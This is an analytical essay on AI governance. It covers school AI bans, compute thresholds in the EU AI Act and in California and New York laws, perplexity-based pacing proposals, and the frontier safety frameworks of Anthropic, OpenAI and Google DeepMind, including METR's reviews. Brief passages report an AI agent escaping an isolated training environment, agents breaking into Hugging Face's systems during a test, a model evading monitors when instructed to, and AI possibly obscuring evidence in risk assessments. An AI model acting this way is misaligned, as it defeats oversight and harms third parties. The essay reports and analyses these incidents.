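Students also have to apply the standard to themselves, and age matters most here. Students trying out New York's high school pilots told Assembly Member Jo Anne Simon that they wanted to think critically and didn't want AI to hand them answers, but she added that young people don't necessarily know the difference. Even university students misjudge what helps them. Walker and colleagues found that students often reported a better experience with AI without learning any more. A nine-year-old who feels that a chatbot taught her fractions has no good way to check whether it did.

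A ban also does less harm to a nine-year-old than to a nineteen-year-old. Nobody has shown that an ordinary third grader loses much by learning fractions from a teacher and a worksheet, and the exceptions protect many of the children who would lose more. A seventeen-year-old taking a programming course could lose a lot. New York's line between eighth and ninth grade is a crude proxy for maturity, but it roughly follows this difference. Los Angeles replaced a condition that distinguished between students with a ban that treats a six-year-old and a seventeen-year-old alike. That is harder to justify, except as a pause while the district writes a better policy.

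In its pilots, New York City chooses tools that are meant to leave the thinking to the student and limits how long students use them, so teachers don't have to judge every conversation. Quill, a reading and writing program, is limited to 15 minutes a week. The weak point is how the city chooses the tools. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says the standard software review currently covers data privacy and security, and that the capacity to evaluate effects on learning still has to be built.

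It is also unclear how much the city will learn from its year without AI. Every school must follow the ban through eighth grade, so there will be no New York classrooms with AI to compare with those without it. Pilot schools apply to join, so they may differ from schools that don't apply. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and give students at all the schools that applied the same unaided test in June.

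### Exams without devices

Some universities have changed how they assess students so that they have less to police. The University of Sydney calls its version a "two-lane approach". The first lane is secure assessments, such as supervised exams, in which teachers can forbid AI. The second is open assessments, such as essays written at home, in which students may use it.

Neither supervised exams nor open coursework relies on AI-detection software. In an exam hall without devices, an invigilator enforces the ban on AI tools by looking for a phone, which takes very little judgement. A false accusation is unlikely because an honest student won't be holding one. Open coursework allows AI, so the teacher can mark the quality of the work.

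Suppose 120 students in a course each write four essays at home, and 20% of the 480 essays use AI despite a ban. The detector from the earlier example would flag about 85 essays, eight of which would be false accusations. Investigating each flagged essay for an hour would take teachers 85 hours. Replacing the essays with two supervised two-hour exams, with 30 students to a room, would take 16 hours of supervision. Teachers would have to write and mark the exams, but they would no longer have to mark the essays.

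Exams also shift the harm from misuse onto the student responsible. A student who had a model do her homework arrives at the exam unprepared, as the students on the maths platform apparently did, and gets a lower mark. The school doesn't have to catch her, so no classmate risks a false accusation. This works better for adults than for children, who may not see how homework in October affects a test in January.

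A two-hour exam in a hall can't test some skills, such as archival research in history, and students who write slowly or panic under time pressure do worse than they would at home. Some disabled students need a computer, so the school has to provide one that is offline. A teacher can test some of what the exam misses by talking briefly with each student about their project, though 15 minutes for each of 120 students takes 30 hours.

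Younger pupils can do the equivalent by writing in class, without formal exams. A teacher who bases marks on what pupils write by hand in front of her, and treats homework as practice, does not need to find out who wrote the homework. However, the writing takes up class time she could have spent teaching.

### After the last bell

In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school, according to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. Many educators told Axios there is no way to stop students from using ChatGPT on their own devices. When asked about cheating at home, Samuels said the city would keep supporting its teachers and that talking with parents was important, but he did not name a tool for detecting AI-written work.

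The Los Angeles school district has no policy yet for devices it doesn't own. Its technology chief said it can track AI use on a personal device when the student is logged into a school account. The district can therefore detect AI use by students who forget to log out, but not by those who switch to a private account.

*LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that the district enforces its ban with software on student laptops and tablets. A child whose only computer is the school's may therefore lose access at home too, while a classmate with her own laptop loses it only during lessons. If the classmate has a model write her homework, she may learn less than the first child. But if she uses it to go over a maths lesson she didn't follow, or her parents pay for a good AI tutor, the ban has widened the gap between them. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether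 AI reduces or reinforces educational inequality, so it is hard to say which outcome is more common.

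## Compute thresholds: how fast a numerical line goes out of date

A school can leave an age limit alone for years because thirteen-year-olds in 2030 will be about as mature as thirteen-year-olds are today. Laws that regulate frontier AI rely on a proxy that goes out of date much faster. They apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, or compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication, and a modern AI chip performs about a quadrillion of them a second.

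Legislators mainly care about how dangerous a model is, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, and experts often disagree about it afterwards. Compute is much easier to determine. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips in advance, so it knows before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, and an official can check the number without judging the model's danger. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. And because the largest training runs cost tens of millions of dollars or more, a high threshold excludes universities and most small companies.

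### Counting the operations

A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out the adjustments.

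A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The EU's line is 10^25, so this model falls below it. Its developer could add almost 9 trillion tokens before crossing.

An official who doubts the developer's figures can make a second estimate from the hardware. If ten thousand chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40% of that in practice, together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 in about 29 days. If a developer rented that many chips for three months and reports 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the official has a reason to ask what the chips did for the rest of the time.

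Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters. The formula also covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, to teach the model to solve problems and follow instructions. California's law expressly counts this later training and the EU counts the cumulative total, so developers have to add the later compute to the formula's result.

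### What happens above the line

None of the compute laws bans a model for being too large. Crossing the line gives the developer duties.

| Law | Line (FLOP) | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | The developer reports its training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk, and the provider must assess and reduce it | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
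| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer publishes reports on new models and reports serious incidents; one with revenue above $500 million also publishes a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Schuett and colleagues note that the American order required reports on systems more advanced than any that then existed. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

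The EU's line is a rebuttable presumption. A provider whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, based on criteria such as its test results, training data and number of users. Officials can therefore avoid judging ordinary cases but still make exceptions on both sides of the line. Under California's law, by contrast, a developer above 10^26 can't get an exemption by proving that its model is harmless, and officials can't add a dangerous model that was trained with less compute.

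The threshold determines who has the duties, but much of what those duties require is still open. According to European Parliament researchers, the Commission had not even requested technical standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. Companies can follow the code of practice, but only official standards would give them a presumption of conformity.

Enforcement in the EU is new. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

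Thirty-six people can't judge every model uploaded to the internet, but they can look closely at a few dozen. This is probably the best argument for a compute line, and Heim and Koessler made a version of it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which recommends compute as an initial filter. Mistakes also matter less with a filter than with a ban, because the developer of a harmless model above the line has to do paperwork but can still sell the product.

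Congress may yet replace the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies (a standard) and a federal power to block unsafe models in September. Their draft would also override state AI laws. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the November midterms, though the new Congress could bring national requirements.

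### Why the same number buys more each year

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, performance that took 10^25 FLOP to reach at the start of 2024 would take 10^25 / 2^4.5, or about 4.4 × 10^23, three years later. The estimate is rough, and their range of 5 to 14 months implies that the requirement falls by a factor of between 6 and about 150 over three years. Even at the slow end, a model well below the EU's line could soon match one that had been above it.

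The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early example. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. This took about a twentieth of the chip-hours used to train V3. In DeepSeek's published tests, R1 solved 80% of the problems in a difficult American school maths contest, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 23%. Llama's training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is above the EU's line, while R1, the stronger model at maths, is below it.

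R1's long answers also use compute that nobody counts as training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore uses 7 × 10^13 FLOP to answer in 500 tokens, and about a hundred times as much if it first reasons for 50,000 tokens. The extra reasoning may make the answer far better, but it doesn't change the model's legal status.

Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's answers, causes a similar problem. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train a seven-billion-parameter Alibaba model. The model's total training probably took less than 10^24 FLOP, yet it solved 56% of the contest problems, compared with 9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. To address distillation, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. It still would not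 have covered the Alibaba model, because R1 was itself far below New York's threshold for a frontier model.

Large developers have also found ways to get more from their compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's figures that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. If that happened, a compute line would go out of date even faster.

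The number of models above the line is growing because developers are spending more on training. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, about two years after GPT-4 came out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Many of them will be ordinary products by then, and the EU's evaluators will have less time for each.

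Lowering the threshold would cover more of the capable models now below it, but it would also cover more unremarkable ones. Raising it would have the opposite effect, so either change would fix one problem only by making the other worse.

### Stopping just short

An AI developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under a 10^25 threshold, much as Korobkin's selfish neighbour kept his stereo one decibel below the limit. If many developers did this, models would cluster just below the threshold and leave a gap just above it. Nobody seems to have published good evidence of this. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because leading companies rarely disclose their training compute and outside estimates can be off by a factor of two.

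A model can fall below the line for reasons other than evasion. DeepSeek's V3 used a third of the EU's limit, but American export controls restricted the chips the company could buy, which is enough to explain the model's low compute use. The largest companies also have little reason to stay below the line, because they would have to give up a better model to avoid duties that overlap heavily with safety policies they already publish.

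Companies that modify someone else's model may be more tempted to stay just under a threshold. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, such a company generally takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that plans to use 35% could fairly easily reduce that to 32%.

### A line measured by prediction

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He published OpenAI's own scores on it, even though they show competitors where the company stands.

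Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Before each token, the model gives every possible token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*), and perplexity = e^loss.

Lower loss and perplexity are better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

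After pretraining, OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99, and models began solving open maths problems once the loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

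A threshold based on loss avoids one weakness of a threshold based on compute. If a company learns to train an equally good predictor with half the compute, the new model could fall below a compute threshold, but it would stay on the same side of a loss threshold because its loss would be the same.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Unlike the compute laws, this would be a ban, though a temporary one. The limit would be a rule, but unless developers define the milestone precisely, somebody will have to judge whether they have reached it.

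OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, with evidence of adequate safeguards required at each step. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. In September, when an AI agent broke out of an isolated training environment, OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, a pause they said came "at a real competitive cost".

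Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Joint restraint works only if the parties can detect a breach, which they would struggle to do at present.

Each company tests its models on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 25 tokens, with an average loss of 0.8 per token, while another's splits it into 20, with an average loss of 1.0. The total loss is 20 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the first appears better. Scoring both models per character on a shared test would solve both problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could prepare such a test fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

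It is harder to know what a given score means. Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity is detached from the evaluations people act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Developers choosing the first limit would have to guess whether 0.70, say, was needlessly strict or would come too late.

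### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, describes them in some detail.

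One drawback is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable.

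Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could use a subtler one. Suppose one in a thousand tokens in the test is a particular token, and the company lowers the logarithm of its probability by 40 wherever it appears. The average loss rises by 40 / 1,000 = 0.04. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then score 0.80, although it had lost little except the use of that token.

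Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train its model to predict several tokens at once, even if the change raises the model's loss. The auditors would need to judge the company's reasons or the effect of the change, so enforcing the numerical limit would involve something like a standard.

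Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments (practice tasks in which a model earns rewards) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan and Pachocki both work for companies that the limit would restrict, so neither is a neutral judge of the measure. But this objection doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, because any limit on one stage of training gives companies a reason to put more effort into the others.

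Progress can also build up under a limit. If companies keep improving their algorithms and make training three times as efficient, one that breaks the agreement can catch up very quickly. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit progress in algorithms as well. They still support the simpler proposal if a reasonable third party oversees it, because the delay would provide more time and the parties could correct obvious gaming later.

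### Keeping a line current

A legislature could write a schedule into the law that moves the line automatically. A line that halved every eight months would track the efficiency gains Ho and colleagues estimated, but after a few years it would cover many small developers. Kumar and Manning also consider a line at one tenth of the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, few enough for a small office to handle. But when a rival trained a much bigger model, a dangerous model would drop below the line without having become any safer. Developers might also not know where the line was, since the largest run may be secret.

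Officials can instead revise the line when the evidence changes. The AI Act took three years to negotiate, but it lets the Commission amend the compute line by a delegated act, which Kaminski and Selbst explain avoids the full legislative process. California's technology department must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Commission can react faster, but companies near the line will know to lobby it. Legislators could limit that risk by fixing a range for the line, perhaps from 3 × 10^24 to 10^26, and requiring the Commission to publish its reasons and give six months' notice.

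Using several measures together can cover more of the ways in which models improve, because compute and loss have different blind spots:

| Source of new ability | Does training compute reflect it? | Does pretraining loss reflect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More efficient pretraining | No | Yes |
| More reinforcement learning | Yes, if the law counts later training | No |
| Distillation after pretraining | Only the small model's own training | No |
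| Longer reasoning at run time | No | No |

Since neither measure reflects reasoning at run time, Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what legislators care about, but developers can measure them only once they have a model to test, and the tests require expert judgment.

A law's coverage also depends on how it combines its measures. If a model is covered when it crosses any one of three lines, the law misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones. If a model has to cross all three, the reverse is true, and a developer can avoid the law by staying below whichever line is easiest to manipulate.

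*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing the duties mainly on the developer, for instance on how much it spends on AI research. Auditors already check company accounts, and a developer that switches from pretraining to reinforcement learning still has to pay for the training. A spending threshold would also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells.

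Revenue, which California uses for its heavier duties, is a weaker proxy. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. Any threshold based on size also misses a small group that downloads a powerful model and trains it further for a dangerous purpose. A dozen people doing this with a few rented chips would fall below every threshold in California's law, so a regulator would have to learn about their model some other way.

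## Catastrophic risk: fixed limits or expert judgment

Nobody can take back a model once thieves have copied it, or undo an epidemic that a model helped someone start. Mistakes in publishing and teaching are easier to correct, because a journal can retract a bad paper and a university can restore the marks of a student it wrongly failed. A company that wants to release a dangerous model also has unusual advantages over whoever judges the model. It knows more about the model than any official does, may have spent billions of dollars on it, and can keep arguing until it gets approval.

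### When a wrong yes is worse than a wrong no

These conditions greatly change Schauer's comparison of rules and discretion. In a hypothetical case, a law forbids training above a set threshold. Of 1,000 proposed runs that would cross it, 200 are harmless and 800 are dangerous. Experts who can grant exceptions approve half of the harmless runs and 1% of the dangerous ones. They correct 100 of the law's mistakes and make 8 new ones, so by a simple count of mistakes they do far better than the law alone.

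But if a wrong approval does *H* times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the experts do better only when

100 > 8*H*, or *H* < 12.5.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous models, covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a wrong refusal costs $1 billion in delayed products and a wrong approval costs $200 billion, *H* is 200. Expert discretion would then be worth having only if the experts approved fewer than one in 1,600 dangerous runs.

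Expert review is harder when a company can revise a rejected case and submit it again. If reviewers wrongly approve an unsafe model 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, a company that tries five times has a 23% chance of getting the model approved. Reviewers who remember the earlier attempts should do better than that, unless repeated requests wear them down.

A model may also affect the evidence used to assess its risks, though it can't change the amount of compute used to train it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments while being able to deceive people and obscure evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already includes a section in which the company's model, Claude, reviews the assessment of risks from misaligned models.

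### Nobody knows where the line is

All this assumes that runs above the line are mostly dangerous and runs below it are mostly harmless. Dangerous models below the line get no review, and nobody can yet say with confidence where danger starts.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set levels of dangerous ability that would trigger stronger safeguards. When Anthropic (2026) explained its February rewrite of the policy, it said these levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe. But passing isn't strong evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

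Anthropic also drew one line in the wrong place, by its own later account. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, didn't call for those safeguards. It made the threshold a "checkpoint", where it would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but wouldn't automatically have to apply them. A company can correct such a mistake quickly, but in a treaty it might last for decades.

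This is a strong objection to a precise limit on ability, but it also counts against expert judgment. A reviewer who has no good test for danger can't reliably tell a sound safety argument from a persuasive one. Lawmakers who know they lack such a test can at least set a low limit and accept that it will stop some harmless models. Experts can be cautious too, but they have to be cautious again for every model, with the company's lawyers and engineers present. A low limit is hard to keep, though, because each harmless model it stops gives people a reason to ask for an exception.

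### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written their own policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability meant to trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Some laws now require large developers to have and publish such a policy. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added a lower tier of "tracked" levels. According to ConductAtlas, a site that follows changes in companies' terms, an internal body must approve a written safety case before DeepMind broadly deploys a model.

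| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger levels | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | "High" and "Critical" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical and tracked capability levels |
| Test | No fixed tests; staff weigh all the evidence in a risk report every three to six months | Automated tests with preset scores, then "holistic judgment" | Early-warning tests, then a holistic assessment |
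| Safeguard | The company's own plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | For High, safeguards before release; for Critical, safeguards during development too | Mitigations that the safety case has to justify |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

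Company insiders make the decision in every case. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when Anthropic's justification relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the same risk anyway. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is among the most concrete. One way for a model to reach it is to find unknown flaws ("zero-days") in well-protected software and write working attacks on them. The wording mixes the two forms:

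| Words in the threshold | Rule or standard | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Rule | An attack works or it doesn't, and the software's makers either knew of the flaw or didn't |
| "of all severity levels" | Mostly rule | The security industry has scales for scoring severity |
| "in many" | Standard | Three systems might be many, or thirty |
| "hardened real-world critical systems" | Standard | Somebody has to decide how much protection makes a system "hardened" and which systems are "critical" |
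| "without human intervention" | Mostly rule | Testers can log what people did, but may disagree about whether setting up the tools counts |

A model can also qualify by carrying out "novel" attack strategies when given only a general goal, and "novel" is a standard as well.

A numerical threshold can still require judgment. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to reach double the rate the company would expect without much help from AI. Nobody can observe that baseline, so staff have to estimate it. They also have to judge whether automation, rather than more chips or people, plausibly caused the doubling. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. In the July version, it specified that steady progress doesn't cross the threshold even if progress would have slowed badly without AI, and conceded that the threshold "has proven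 difficult to operationalize".

### What became of the promises to pause

Anthropic's original policy came close to a conditional ban. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if training outpaced the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

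The February 2026 rewrite dropped the unconditional commitment. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses its threshold for automated research. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and must then match them. Neither commitment applies if one rival is careful and another is reckless, which is when a race is most likely. Anthropic has said that it may pause in other cases too and would strongly consider it, but that leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

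Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make things worse, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that the ambiguous thresholds gave it little evidence to persuade others, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it couldn't achieve some of the safeguards alone. A report from the research organisation RAND, for instance, describes security against hackers working for the most capable states as "currently not possible".

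Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any laboratory's safety promises. His follow-up post adds that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

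Anthropic's argument about rivals is a good reason never to promise an unconditional pause, but a weaker reason to withdraw the promise, because the company already had rivals when it made it in 2023. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, hadn't yet arisen. It therefore withdrew the promise before it could require a long pause, which is when other people would have needed the company to keep it.

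OpenAI moved in a similar direction a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously said it wouldn't release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 version, it can release a more dangerous model with sufficient safeguards, and can relax those safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. To relax them, it must confirm the rival's release, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. But OpenAI kept one plain instruction to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

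That instruction became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

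On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and it restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September.

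The threshold probably contributed to the delay, but so did an accident. OpenAI says the two-week pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved. A break-in that has already happened is much easier to recognise than an ability to carry out "many" of them.

OpenAI's test results also show how quickly measurements stop being useful. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. It also had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, and the model developed working attacks on both. The decision that Astra was Critical rested on all of this evidence because no single score was enough to decide it.

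OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that outsiders cannot tell whether the company's "Critical" level matches any other developer's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. For example, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A cautious reviewer of the release could have read the framework correctly and either accepted or rejected the safeguards.

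The two companies had partly switched roles by then. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious in public, said that same week that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that had slowed it down.

Google DeepMind had less to withdraw, because its policy works mainly as a check before release. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end in explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new lower tier and a stronger security standard as improvements, but calls the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

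### METR reviews Anthropic's judgment

Anthropic does let outsiders check some of its reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's October 2026 review is some of the best public evidence on how well a standard works at this level.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out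 of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic didn't remove anything, and METR says its conclusions didn't change.

Whether Anthropic passed depends on whether the standard requires the risk to be low or requires Anthropic to show that it is. METR tentatively concluded that the risk was low, but the answer to whether Anthropic showed this is much closer to no. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry call for "a strong argument" that AI systems won't carry out catastrophic sabotage, which is a demand for proof. They also allow early arguments to rely heavily on what models can't do, so Anthropic could reply that it meets this test for now, but that reply will weaken as models become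 more capable. A standard for catastrophic risk therefore has to state who carries the burden of proof, because reviewers will often conclude that the risk is probably low but hasn't been shown to be.

Reviews of another part of Anthropic's reports reached similar conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's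 threshold also refers to a doubling, but it uses a different baseline and requires a judgment about the cause.

METR had much better access for the November work, but the public learned less from it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even without redactions, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Courts make standards more predictable by publishing their reasons, but other AI developers can't learn much from a decision if they aren't allowed to read the reasons for it.

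Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses the ties, including a shared research centre where some AI company staff work. Its willingness to publish "far from adequate" suggests that the ties haven't silenced it. The lack of authority is the bigger problem because METR, unlike a bank examiner, can write about changes but not order them.

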